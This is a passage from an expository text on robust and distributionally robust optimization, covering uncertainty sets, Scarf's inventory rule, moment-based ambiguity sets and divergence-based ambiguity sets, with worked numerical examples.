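This is the robust problem of the first section, with a loss that equals the cost when the plan satisfies the constraints and is infinite when it doesn't. It suits a planner who must fix x before she learns the data and who cannot tolerate a small violation. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski mention a chemical plant that breaks raw materials into components and then recombines them. The second stage cannot use more of a component than the first stage yields. The formula is stricter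 than necessary if some decisions can wait until part of the data is known. The 2009 book also develops an adjustable version, in which later decisions are functions of what the planner has learned by then.

### From infinitely many constraints to finitely many

An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many values, so the robust counterpart has infinitely many constraints. Duality reduces them to a finite number. Take one constraint, aᵀx ≤ b, and suppose that a can be any vector that satisfies the linear inequalities Da ≤ d. The plan x meets the constraint for every such a exactly when

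max over a of {aᵀx : Da ≤ d} ≤ b.

For a fixed x, the left side is itself a linear program, in which nature chooses a. Every linear program with an optimal solution has a *dual*, a second linear program with the same optimal value, which minimizes where the first one maximizes. Here the dual is

min over y of {dᵀy : Dᵀy = x, y ≥ 0}.

So x is safe exactly when some y ≥ 0 satisfies Dᵀy = x and dᵀy ≤ b. The planner can replace the original constraint in her program with these finitely many linear conditions on x and y.

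For example, suppose the constraint is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≤ 10, where a₁ and a₂ each lie between 1 and 3 and their sum is at most 5. The plan x = (2, 2) is safe because multiplying a₁ + a₂ ≤ 5 by 2 gives 2a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ 10, so the constraint holds for every possible pair of coefficients. The multiplier 2 is the only nonzero entry of y. Duality guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a plan is safe.

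Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust optimization* (2002) gives the general theorem, which also covers sets with curved boundaries, such as ellipsoids. The size of the new problem grows only polynomially with the size of the set's description. Checking the extreme points one by one would be impractical, since 40 coefficients that each vary in an interval have about a trillion combinations of extreme values. The result is specific to linear constraints. With quadratic constraints, even a box of possible values can make the robust counterpart NP-hard, and one has to settle for approximations.

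### Intervals and ellipsoids

Write each coefficient as aⱼ = aⱼ⁰ + δⱼζⱼ, where aⱼ⁰ is the nominal value, δⱼ is the largest possible error and ζⱼ lies between −1 and 1. An *interval set* allows every combination of such errors. The worst combination gives each ζⱼ the sign of xⱼ, so the robust constraint is

Σ aⱼ⁰xⱼ + Σ δⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

Replacing each |xⱼ| with a new variable yⱼ, subject to −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, turns this back into a linear program.

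Linear programs of this kind go back to Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973). Soyster let each column of A vary within its own convex set and required the resource constraints to hold for every possible choice of columns. He could solve this problem through an auxiliary linear program that, in effect, sets every entry of A to its largest possible value, which is why Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call this case extremely conservative.

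According to Nemirovski's *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (2012), other researchers completely ignored the subject for more than two decades. Interest revived around 1997, when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and independently El Ghaoui, Oustry and Lebret, extended it to ellipsoids and to wider classes of convex problems.

Control engineers had meanwhile developed the same idea independently. In the 1930s, Hendrik Bode and others introduced the *stability margin* for feedback amplifiers, which measures how much the feedback gain can change before the system becomes unstable. Even a low probability of instability is too dangerous in an aircraft or reactor, so designers wanted stability for every plausible value of the system's parameters. Methods that optimized average performance could not guarantee any such margin. This criticism led to H∞ control, which generalizes the margin to systems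 with many inputs and outputs. In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) note that their requirement on a feasible solution is the same as the one in robust control.

An *ellipsoidal set* limits the errors jointly, by requiring Σ ζⱼ² ≤ Ω² for a chosen number Ω. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the constraint becomes

Σ aⱼ⁰xⱼ + Ω√(Σ δⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b.

The square root makes this a *conic quadratic program* instead of a linear one. Interior-point methods, which became practical in the 1990s, solve it with about as much computation as a linear program of similar size. This version differs from the interval version only in its safety margin, which grows with the square root of the sum of squares instead of the plain sum.

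### How a tiny error ruins an optimal plan

PILOT4 is a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a public library of test problems for optimization software. One constraint requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.387. In the optimal solution that the commercial solver CPLEX found, one term contributes about +104,958 to that sum and seven others together contribute about −104,935, so the sum only just meets the requirement.

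The large positive term has a coefficient of exactly 1, which probably reflects the structure of the problem. The other seven have coefficients such as −15.79081 and −8.598819, which Ben-Tal and colleagues reasonably assume are measurements or forecasts, accurate to three or four digits at best. If all seven are off by 0.1% in the unfavorable direction, the sum falls by 104.9, about 450% of the required amount. Even with independent random errors of up to 0.1%, the plan violates the constraint half the time, and it misses by more than 150% of the requirement with a probability of 18%.

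Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 NETLIB programs to find out how common such cases are. They perturbed the coefficients at random by up to 0.01%, except for those in equality constraints and simple numbers such as 2 or 0.25, which they treated as exact. In 13 of the 90 programs, the nominal solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In six of those the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%. They then computed robust solutions with both interval and ellipsoidal sets. Protecting against errors of 0.1%, ten times the size of those in the test, never worsened the objective by more than 1%.

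Nobody knows the true coefficients of these programs, so the study cannot show how many plans would have failed in use. Operators might also have repaired some on the spot, as the drug company does by making less of the drug. But roughly one program in seven was fragile under errors far smaller than those in most measurements, and making the solutions robust barely worsened their objective values. That is a good reason to at least compute the robust solution.

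Optimization tends to produce fragile plans for two reasons. First, a linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region, where several constraints hold with no slack. If a constraint has no slack and its errors are symmetric, the plan violates it about half the time. Second, the nominal problem doesn't penalize a plan for relying on huge terms that cancel, or on a price advantage of 0.05%, as in the drug example. The plan with the lowest calculated cost often depends most heavily on the exact figures. This resembles the optimizer's curse, but here errors can make the plan infeasible as well as more costly than calculated.

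The small loss in nominal performance from robustness has a related explanation. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski observe that practical problems often have a large set of nearly optimal solutions. The nominal optimum lies on the edge of this set, while the robust one lies well inside it. In one example, they designed a cantilever arm out of thin bars to be as stiff as possible under one main load. A stray force a tenth as large, from an unplanned direction, could raise the *compliance* of this arm, a measure of how far a structure gives way, from 1 to more than 3,360. The robust arm had a compliance of 1.0024 under the main load and at most 1.003 under any such stray force.

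### The circular antenna

The most detailed comparison of interval and ellipsoidal sets comes from an antenna design in the 2002 survey by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. The antenna has 40 concentric rings. Ring j has a known response to a wave arriving at an angle θ above the plane of the rings, and the designer chooses a weight xⱼ to multiply that response. The antenna's total response is the sum of these weighted responses. It should lie between 0.9 and 1 for angles from 77° to 90° and be as close to zero as possible from 0° to 70°. The linear program minimizes the *sidelobe level*, which is the largest response between 0° and 70°.

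Amplifiers never reproduce a weight exactly. The researchers multiplied each weight by 1 plus an independent random error and simulated 100 antennas for each design and error size. They built both robust designs to withstand errors of 0.1%. The table gives the sidelobe level for each case. For cases with errors, it gives the range over the 100 antennas.

| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
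|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Interval | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

With errors of 0.1%, the nominal design is useless because its unwanted response is hundreds of times larger than the signal it should pick up. The cause is the same cancellation as in PILOT4. No ring's response exceeds π in size, so an error of 0.1% in every weight can change the total by at most 0.001π times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A jump to 536 therefore requires that sum to exceed 170,000, although the total response without errors never exceeds 1. The margin in a robust constraint grows with the size of the weights, which discourages such solutions, much as regularization does in machine learning.

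Even with errors 20 times larger than those the robust designs were built for, the interval design met every constraint and the ellipsoidal design missed one by at most 0.009. The ellipsoidal design's sidelobe level was about 40% lower than the interval design's. That is still more than three times the nominal level of 0.018, but no one could build an antenna that achieves the nominal figure.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

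Critics usually complain that robust optimization prepares for disasters that will not happen. This complaint is fair when an interval set covers many independent errors, because the set guards against all of them being at their worst together. Ben-Tal and colleagues give the example of an investor who can choose among 199 risky assets and a bank deposit that pays 5%. Every risky asset has a worst possible return below 5%, so the interval solution puts all the money in the bank, even though many independent assets will almost never all do badly in the same year.

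The ellipsoid takes this into account. Suppose the ζⱼ are independent, have mean zero and lie between −1 and 1. For any fixed plan x, the total error Σ δⱼxⱼζⱼ then exceeds the ellipsoidal margin with probability at most e^(−Ω²/2), which is less than one in a million when Ω = 5.26. If each error can change the sum by up to 1, the interval margin is 100 for 100 errors and 10,000 for 10,000 errors, while the ellipsoidal margin is 52.6 and 526. The interval margin is smaller when there are fewer than about 28 such errors. A planner can get the benefit of both sets by using their intersection.

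For the investor, this intersection with Ω = 3.255 gives a portfolio with at least a 99.5% probability of returning 12% or more. This guarantee is cautious. In a simulation where each asset took one of its two extreme returns with equal probability, the portfolio fell short about a tenth as often as the allowed 0.5%. Reducing Ω to 2.589 raised the target return to 14.7%, and the simulated risk of missing it was 0.47%. But that risk applies only to the simulated distribution. The general bound, which covers many distributions, guarantees only that the risk is at most about 3.5% at that Ω. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim's budget of uncertainty offers similar protection while keeping the program linear.

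The ellipsoid can protect a plan even when it contains none of the errors that can occur. If every ζⱼ is either −1 or 1, then Σ ζⱼ² equals the number of errors, n, so every possible outcome lies outside the ellipsoid when n is greater than Ω². The plan is still protected because the planner fixes x before the errors occur, and only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ possible outcomes would be disastrous for that x. An uncertainty set can therefore be a way to calculate a sensible margin, even if it does not contain the outcomes that might occur.

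This answer to the charge of conservatism depends on the errors being independent. In the case with 10,000 errors, suppose that one badly calibrated instrument shifts every term by 0.1 in the harmful direction. The total error is then 1,000, which is almost twice the ellipsoidal margin but well within the interval margin of 10,000. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski restrict the probabilistic argument to cases with strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that large ones are rare. Without such reasons, a planner who chooses the ellipsoid because its margin is smaller may have too little protection.

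Whether the uncertainty set uses intervals or ellipsoids, robust optimization can also be conservative because the planner must choose x before learning the data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example with nonnegative x₁ and x₂ and the constraints a₁x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + a₂x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. The uncertain coefficients a₁ and a₂ lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and always sum to 2. At least one of them is therefore 1 or more, and a planner who knows which one can satisfy the constraints with either (1, 0) or (0, 1). But no single x works for every case, so the robust counterpart has no solution. If the coefficients in different constraints vary independently and the possible plans stay within a bounded region, the robust optimum equals the optimal cost under the worst data, as at a saddle point in Wald's game. Choosing x first then doesn't increase the planner's worst-case cost.

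Ben-Tal and colleagues also defend not using probabilities. PILOT4 is a single problem with fixed but unknown data, so they think a distribution of the true data given the recorded data probably makes no sense. Savage would have disagreed, since he thought probabilities could also express uncertainty about a fixed number. Ben-Tal and colleagues have a stronger practical argument, which is that estimating a general distribution over many coefficients takes an unrealistic number of observations, whereas an engineer can often give a range for each one.

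There are choices in between, however. The bound e^(−Ω²/2) holds for every distribution under which the errors are independent, have mean zero and stay within their ranges, so a planner who relies on it is already guarding against a set of distributions. An *ambiguous chance constraint*, as Ben-Tal and colleagues call it, requires the plan to satisfy the original constraint with at least a stated probability under every distribution in such a set. When the set contains every distribution on 𝒰, this requirement is the robust counterpart again, and a smaller set makes it less strict.

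## Ambiguity sets defined by moments

A shop manager often knows her average weekly sales and how far sales usually stray from that average, even though she may be unable to give a useful range for next week. A *moment ambiguity set* contains every distribution whose moments match the known values. The *moments* of a random quantity D are the expected values of its powers, E[D], E[D²] and so on. The first two determine the mean and the standard deviation.

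### Scarf's inventory problem

In *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), Herbert Scarf studied a buyer who must order stock before she knows the demand D. She buys y units at a cost of c each and sells what she can at a price of p. Leftover units are worthless, so her profit is p × min(y, D) − cy. If she knew the distribution of D, she would add units as long as p times the chance of selling the next one exceeded c. She would stop where P(D ≤ y) equals (p − c)/p, which is called the *critical ratio*.

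Scarf supposed that she knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand, and that demand cannot be negative. Her ambiguity set contains every distribution that fits these facts, and she looks for the order with the highest worst-case expected profit. Gallego and Moon (1993), in *The distribution free newsboy problem*, gave a very short proof of his solution. Sales equal demand minus unmet demand, so nature reduces the profit by raising the expected unmet demand. Write (D − y)⁺ for the unmet demand, which is D − y when that is positive and zero otherwise. It equals half of |D − y| + (D − y). The mean of |D − y| is at most the square root of the mean of (D − y)², which is σ² + (y − μ)². Therefore

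E[(D − y)⁺] ≤ ½[√(σ² + (y − μ)²) − (y − μ)].

The two sides are equal when |D − y| is constant, so the worst distribution has demand at only two points, equally far below and above y. Substituting the bound into the expected profit and setting the derivative to zero gives Scarf's rule:

y = μ + (σ/2)(√((p − c)/c) − √(c/(p − c))).

The worst-case profit at this order is (p − c)μ − σ√(c(p − c)). Du, Han and Zuluaga (2012), in *A distribution-free risk-reward newsvendor model*, describe the first term as the profit on the mean demand and the second as a loss due to incomplete information.

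For orders below (μ² + σ²)/(2μ), the lower of the two points would be negative, but demand cannot be negative. The worst distribution then puts probability σ²/(μ² + σ²) on zero demand and the rest on a demand of (μ² + σ²)/μ. Each unit in such an order sells with probability μ²/(μ² + σ²), so if (c/p)(1 + σ²/μ²) exceeds 1, each unit loses money on average and the buyer should order nothing.

Suppose μ = 100, σ = 30 and p = 10. At c = 1 the rule orders 140. The worst distribution for this order has demand of 90 with probability 0.9 and 190 with probability 0.1, which gives an expected profit of 810. Any order between 90 and 190 would earn the same against that distribution, so 140 is a best response to it and the pair is a saddle point. A buyer who knew that demand was normal would order 138. If she ordered 140 instead, her expected profit of about 847 would fall by less than 0.10.

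At c = 9 the margin is thin, and the rule gives an order of 60 with a worst-case profit of only 10. If σ rises to 40, (c/p)(1 + σ²/μ²) is 1.044 and the rule gives an order of zero. In the worst case, small orders then sell with probability only 0.862, so each unit brings in 8.62 on average but costs 9. The order drops abruptly from about 56 to zero as σ passes 33.3. With normal demand and σ = 40, an order of 49 would still earn about 30 on average.

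More uncertainty about demand raises the order when p is more than twice c and lowers it when p is less. Du and colleagues found a similar formula for a buyer who also dislikes variable profits. If she maximizes expected profit minus one standard deviation of profit, her order at c = 1 falls from 140 to about 121.

### How the rule compares with ordinary forecasts

The agreement with normal demand does not extend to very high margins. The table gives both orders for μ = 100 and σ = 30.

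| Critical ratio | Order for normal demand | Scarf's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 138 | 140 |
| 0.95 | 149 | 162 |
| 0.99 | 170 | 248 |
| 0.999 | 193 | 574 |

*On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018) recounts that Scarf had already noticed this pattern. He compared his rule with a normal approximation to Poisson demand and found the orders very close for critical ratios from 0.05 to 0.95. Scarf's rule fits exponential demand less well, because the standard deviation equals the mean. With a mean of 100, his order jumps from zero to 100 at a critical ratio of one half, where the best order is 69.

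Real demand can be far more variable than that. Gallego, Katircioglu and Ramachandran (2002), in *A Note on the Inventory Management of High Risk Items*, examined a semiconductor product whose weekly demand had a mean of 207 and a standard deviation of 459. The product cost $5, sold for $10 and had a salvage value of $3. They evaluated several order quantities on the recorded demand. The formula for normal demand gave an order of 467 units, which lost $291 on average. Scarf's rule, adjusted for the salvage value, gave an order of zero. The best order in hindsight was 100 units, which earned $63, and an order based on a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation earned $29.

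Scarf's rule avoided the large loss here but also passed up a small profit. The same researchers compared the policies in an example with a mean and standard deviation of 100. The lognormal order had an expected profit of $4,116 if demand was lognormal and $510 in the worst case. Scarf's order had an expected profit of $3,653 if demand was lognormal and $917 in the worst case. A buyer who uses Scarf's rule therefore gives up about 11% of her expected profit if the lognormal forecast is right, but raises her worst-case expected profit by about 80%.

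### From two moments to a general method

Scarf's proof depends on the particular form of the inventory problem, so others looked for methods that work with other losses and moments. Jitka Dupačová published work from 1966 onward on problems in which the planner knows the range of the random quantity, some of its lower moments or other features of its distribution. Kuhn and colleagues date the start of modern DRO to several papers of the 2000s, including those by Dimitris Bertsimas and Ioana Popescu in 2002 and 2005.

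The worst-case distribution is hard to find directly because it has infinitely many unknown probabilities. But it has to satisfy only a few constraints, so duality turns the problem into one with a few unknowns. These are the coefficients r, q and Q of a function r + qD + QD² that must be at least as large as the loss for every possible D. The function's expected value, r + qμ + Q(μ² + σ²), is the same for every distribution in the set, so it is an upper bound on the risk. Under mild conditions, the lowest such bound equals the worst-case risk.

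For the order of 140 above, the function (D − 90)²/200 is always at least as large as the unmet demand, because it is never negative and subtracting D − 140 from it leaves (D − 190)²/200, which is never negative either. Its expected value is (900 + 100)/200 = 5, so no distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30 can have an expected unmet demand above 5. The function equals the unmet demand only at 90 and 190, so the worst distribution puts all its probability on those two points.

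With more moments, the bounding function becomes a polynomial of higher degree. The formulas for three or four moments contain roots of cubic and quartic equations, and a general formula for higher moments is out of reach. Bertsimas and Popescu, and Jean Lasserre, computed the bounds numerically instead. A polynomial in one variable is never negative exactly when it is a sum of squares, or equivalently, when it can be written using a *positive semidefinite* matrix, meaning a symmetric matrix M with vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Minimizing a linear objective under such matrix conditions is a *semidefinite program*, which interior-point methods can solve efficiently.

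Bertsimas and Popescu applied their bounds to option pricing. A call option pays (S − K)⁺, where S is the stock price at expiry and K is a fixed price. Unmet demand has the same form, so Scarf's bound also limits the option's expected payoff, as Andrew Lo had noticed in 1987. Machine learning researchers used a related bound to build a classifier, the minimax probability machine. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Moment Ambiguity Sets* (Nie, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for problems whose objectives and constraints are polynomials in the decision variables. The method solves a sequence of semidefinite approximations, which converges under certain assumptions.

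### The Delage–Ye model

Scarf's buyer knows μ and σ exactly, but in practice she would have to estimate them. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, therefore allowed for errors in the moments as well as ignorance of the distribution's form. Let ξ be a random vector, such as the returns of several stocks, with estimated mean μ̂ and covariance matrix Σ̂. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution that satisfies three conditions:

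- ξ lies in a given set S, called the *support*, with probability 1;
- (E[ξ] − μ̂)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹(E[ξ] − μ̂) ≤ γ₁;
- E[(ξ − μ̂)(ξ − μ̂)ᵀ] ⪯ γ₂Σ̂.

The condition with γ₁ keeps the true mean inside an ellipsoid that is centered on the estimated mean and is longer in directions where the data vary more. In the last condition, A ⪯ B means that B − A is positive semidefinite. For any mix of stocks in a portfolio, this condition limits the expected squared deviation from the estimated return to at most γ₂ times the estimated variance. In one dimension, with an estimated mean of 100, a standard deviation of 30, γ₁ = 0.04 and γ₂ = 1.2, the true mean can be anywhere from 94 to 106, and the expected squared deviation from 100 is at most 1,080. Both γ₁ and γ₂ control the size of the set, and Delage and Ye worked out how large they must be for the set to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability.

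The calculation again uses a quadratic function that bounds the loss from above:

g(ξ) = r + qᵀ(ξ − μ̂) + (ξ − μ̂)ᵀQ(ξ − μ̂).

Over the ambiguity set, the expected value of g is at most

r + √γ₁‖Σ̂^(1/2)q‖ + γ₂ tr(Σ̂Q),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term with γ₁ allows for the largest permitted error in the mean, and the term with γ₂ for the largest permitted spread. Suppose the loss is the largest of several linear functions aₖᵀξ + bₖ, as it is for an investor with a piecewise linear utility. Then g must be at least as large as each of them. If S contains all vectors, this is true exactly when, for every k, the matrix

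[ Q, (q − aₖ)/2 ; (q − aₖ)ᵀ/2, r − bₖ − aₖᵀμ̂ ]

is positive semidefinite. The planner can minimize the bound over r, q, Q and her own decision at the same time, which makes the whole problem one semidefinite program.

The upper bound on the covariance also helps when S is smaller. Because the condition is an inequality, Q must be positive semidefinite, so g is convex. Checking that g stays above a linear function on a convex support is then an easy convex problem. If the set fixed the covariance exactly, g could be nonconvex, and the check could be NP-hard even on a box. Moderate-sized problems can be solved quickly. RSOME's *Distributionally Robust Portfolio under Moment Uncertainty*, a software tutorial, reports a solution time of about 0.02 seconds for eight stocks.

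Delage reported a test on the prices of 30 stocks from 1992 to 2007. It compared the robust portfolio with one chosen by a stochastic program that treated the estimated distribution as exact. Over 300 experiments, the robust portfolio did better 79% of the time, and the average improvement was 67%. This is good evidence that the optimizer's curse is costly in portfolio selection, where small errors in estimated returns can lead to large bets. But the experiments all used the same stocks and the same period, so they are far from 300 independent tests. Simpler precautions, such as dividing the money equally, might also have avoided those bets, so the comparison does not show that an investor needs DRO to avoid them.

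In another application, Delage found that the worst distribution can have no spread. An airline must choose its fleet 10 to 20 years ahead without knowing future ticket revenue, operating costs or lease prices. Because it can adapt later by reassigning, renting or leasing out aircraft, its profit is a convex function of these quantities, and variation around the mean raises its expected profit. The covariance condition sets only an upper limit on spread, so the ambiguity set includes the distribution with all its mass at the mean, which is the worst case. The airline can therefore get a robust plan by using average values, provided that the uncertainty affects only the objective and the airline cares only about expected profit.

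Delage tested this on three fleets, the largest with 13 aircraft types and 535 flights. The robust plan for that fleet took 30 seconds to compute, compared with six hours for a stochastic program with 100 scenarios. He calculated that, across the three cases, knowing the full distribution rather than just the mean and covariance could improve profits by at most 8%, so a detailed probability model would not be worth more than that to an airline.

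### The implausible worst case

The main objection to moment sets is that very different distributions can have the same moments. Normal demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30 is in the same set as demand that is always either 90 or 190. Ten years of sales records could make the second possibility absurd, but it would stay in the set, because more data only make the estimates of the moments more precise. Kuhn and colleagues say this is why researchers turned to sets that contain only distributions close to the data.

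Zizhuo Wang, Peter Glynn and Yinyu Ye, whom Das and colleagues quote, made the objection specifically about Scarf's rule. They worried that a decision might guard against an unrealistic two-point distribution and do badly in more likely cases, and they thought this drawback would be hard to fix.

One remedy is to add what the planner knows about the distribution's shape. Popescu, and later Van Parys, Goulart and Kuhn, developed methods for sets restricted to *unimodal* distributions, whose density has a single peak, and Popescu also treated symmetric ones. Most of these problems have no closed-form solution, but semidefinite or similar programs can solve them. In the example with c = 1, suppose the buyer also knows that demand is symmetric and unimodal. The worst distribution is still odd, since demand is exactly 100 with a probability of 0.7 and is otherwise spread evenly from about 5 to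 195. But her robust order falls from 140 to 132, and her worst-case profit rises from 810 to about 837, close to the 847 she could earn if she knew that demand was normal.

Das and colleagues have a different reply, which is that a buyer uses the order and not the worst-case distribution. The worst distribution changes with the order, but they show that there is one fixed distribution under which Scarf's order is optimal for every price and cost. For demand w of at least (μ² + σ²)/(2μ), its cumulative distribution function is

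F\*(w) = ½(1 + (w − μ)/√((w − μ)² + σ²)).

The remaining probability, σ²/(μ² + σ²), is at zero. F\* is a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom whose lower part has been moved to zero. In the example, F\*(140) = ½(1 + 40/50) = 0.9, which is the critical ratio at c = 1. The distribution has mean μ but infinite variance, so it is not in Scarf's ambiguity set. Its upper tail probability falls only as the inverse square of the distance from the mean, which is why orders are very large at critical ratios near 1.

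Earlier researchers had made this observation for demand that could also be negative. Das and colleagues extended it to sets that fix the mean and the moment of order α, for any α above 1. For these sets, the robust order at high critical ratios is also optimal for a distribution whose tail falls roughly like w^(−α). When they mixed a small amount of heavy-tailed demand into an exponential or lognormal distribution in numerical tests, the robust order did better at high critical ratios than the order optimal for the original distribution.

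The strength of this reply depends on the evidence that real demand has heavy tails. Das and colleagues collect a good deal of it, including studies of book sales in Italy, film ratings on Netflix and 626 products from a North American retailer. Much of this evidence concerns differences between products, such as a few bestsellers among thousands of obscure titles. It is relevant to a publisher who does not know which kind a new book will be, but is of little use to a grocer estimating next week's demand for milk. A study of 36 spare parts at a European car manufacturer is closer to the ordinary inventory problem, and heavy-tailed distributions often fit best there too.

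Kleer, van Leeuwaarden and Verseveldt (2024), in *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand*, developed Scarf's approach further for such demand. They derived the sharpest bounds possible given the mean and a measure of dispersion. Their method again reduces the search to two-point distributions.

The heavy-tail argument is a better justification for the large orders under Scarf's rule than for its orders of zero. For the semiconductor product, F\* has an 83% probability of zero demand, which is why the rule gave an order of zero. But demand was 100 units or more in about a quarter of the recorded weeks, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The buyer's records contained the information she needed to place a profitable order, but the mean and standard deviation did not capture it.

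## Ambiguity sets defined by distance from the data

A planner can keep all the information in the records by building the ambiguity set around them. The nominal distribution is then the *empirical distribution* P̂, which gives each of the n recorded cases a probability of 1/n, and the ambiguity set contains every distribution within a chosen distance r of P̂. At r = 0, DRO is the same as ERM. With more data, the planner can reduce r until every distribution in the set is close to the true one, which is not possible with a moment set. Kuhn and colleagues credit the approach to Ben-Tal, den Hertog and co-authors (2013) and to Wang, Glynn and Ye (2016), the critics of Scarf's rule. Narrower versions for portfolio selection date from 2007.

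Suppose a riverside town has records for ten years. It lost $0.1 million in each of the nine years without a flood and $2.0 million in the year with one, so its mean loss is $0.29 million a year. A wall would fix the yearly cost at $0.4 million. This is more than the mean loss, so the town does not build the wall under ERM. Under DRO, the town compares $0.4 million with the worst-case risk of going without the wall. That risk depends on how the town measures distance from the data.

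### Reweighting the recorded cases

A *φ-divergence* compares two distributions case by case, through the ratio of their probabilities. It needs a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. If P gives case i the probability pᵢ and P̂ gives it p̂ᵢ, the divergence is

D(P, P̂) = Σ p̂ᵢ φ(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ).

A case that is absent from the records has p̂ᵢ = 0 and adds to the divergence pᵢ times the limit of φ(s)/s as s → ∞. This limit is therefore the penalty per unit of probability placed on unrecorded cases.

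| Divergence | φ(s) | Price per unit of probability on an unrecorded case |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | s log s − s + 1 | infinite |
| Chi-square | (s − 1)² | infinite |
| Total variation | ½\|s − 1\| | ½ |
| Reverse KL | −log s + s − 1 | 1 |

For some choices of φ, the divergence is infinite whenever a distribution puts probability on an unrecorded case, so the ambiguity set contains only reweightings of the recorded cases. If the divergence can stay finite, the set also includes distributions that put some probability on unrecorded cases. For example, a reverse KL ball of radius r includes distributions that put up to 1 − e^(−r) of the probability on any such case, however extreme. Ben-Tal and co-authors excluded such distributions by restricting their sets to recorded cases for every choice of φ.

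If the outcomes are discrete, the reverse KL ball contains the distributions under which the observed data are at least e^(−nr) times as likely as under P̂. Suppose the probability of a flood rises from 0.1 to 0.25 and that of each dry year falls from 0.1 to 0.083. The town's ten years of records are still about 48% as likely as before, so they are only weak evidence against this distribution. Its expected loss is 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.575, which would justify the wall.

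### The Kullback–Leibler dual

To find the worst case over a KL ball, let nature first pay a price λ > 0 for each unit of divergence. She then maximizes E_P[ℓ] − λKL(P, P̂). Let P_λ be the distribution that multiplies each recorded probability by exp(ℓ/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Writing out the logarithms gives

E_P[ℓ] − λKL(P, P̂) = λ log E_P̂[exp(ℓ/λ)] − λKL(P, P_λ).

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so nature's best choice is P_λ. For every P in a ball of radius r, the same identity shows that E_P[ℓ] is at most λr + λ log E_P̂[exp(ℓ/λ)]. This bound holds for each λ, and the lowest one is the worst-case risk:

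max over P with KL(P, P̂) ≤ r of E_P[ℓ] = inf over λ > 0 of λr + λ log E_P̂[exp(ℓ/λ)].

The planner can now search over one number, λ, instead of infinitely many distributions, and she can optimize it together with her decision. In the example, a radius of 0.0923 gives λ = 1.73. The two terms are then 0.160 and 0.415, which sum to 0.575, the expected loss under the 25% flood probability above. Once r reaches log 10, or about 2.30, the ambiguity set includes the distribution that puts all the probability on the flood year. The worst-case risk is then 2.0, and a larger radius cannot increase it.

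For a fixed λ, the second term of the formula is the *entropic risk measure*, which economists and control engineers use to model aversion to large losses. It is finite for any set of recorded losses. If the planner fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the data and uses it as the nominal distribution, E[exp(ℓ/λ)] can be infinite for every λ, as it is for a lognormal loss. The worst-case risk is then infinite at every positive radius.

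Kuhn and colleagues describe a 2013 result by Hu and Hong on constraints that must hold with a stated probability. Requiring such a constraint to hold with that probability under every distribution in a KL ball is equivalent to requiring it to hold with a higher probability under P̂ alone. For the town, keeping the flood probability to at most 25% under every distribution in the ball is equivalent to keeping it to at most 10% in the records.

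### The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

The chi-square ball has an even simpler solution. Let wᵢ = pᵢ/p̂ᵢ be the weight that nature gives to case i, so that the weights average 1 and the set requires E_P̂[(w − 1)²] ≤ r. With m and s for the mean and standard deviation of the recorded losses,

E_P[ℓ] = E_P̂[wℓ] = m + E_P̂[(w − 1)(ℓ − m)] ≤ m + √r × s.

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, with equality when w = 1 + √r(ℓ − m)/s, which is linear in the loss. The town's losses have a standard deviation of 0.57. At r = 0.25, the flood year gets a weight of 1 + 0.5 × 1.71/0.57 = 2.5 and each dry year gets 0.83, so the worst-case risk is 0.29 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.575. Any radius above about 0.037 justifies the wall.

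The KL ball produced the same distribution at radius 0.0923 because there are only two different losses. With more than two, the KL weights grow exponentially with the loss while the chi-square weights grow linearly, so KL puts more weight on the largest losses.

The formula is exact only if no weight is negative, which requires √r ≤ s/(m − ℓ_min), where ℓ_min is the smallest loss. For the town, this limit is r = 9, where all the probability is on the flood year. If the records instead held nine losses of 2.0 and one of 0.1, the limit would be r = 0.11. At r = 0.25, the formula would then give 2.095, but the true worst case would be 2.0, the largest recorded loss. Beyond the limit, the formula is still a valid upper bound. Up to the limit, DRO penalizes variation in the loss, a connection that machine learning researchers later used for training.

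### Conditional value-at-risk and coherent risk measures

Capping the weights is another way to restrict nature. If no case may have a weight above 1/β, the worst-case distribution gives the maximum weight to the largest losses until the probabilities sum to 1, which happens after the worst fraction β of the cases. The worst-case risk is therefore the average loss over that fraction, the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR). For the worst 20%, the cap is 5. The flood year gets a probability of 0.5 and the dry years share the rest, so CVaR is (2.0 + 0.1)/2 = 1.05.

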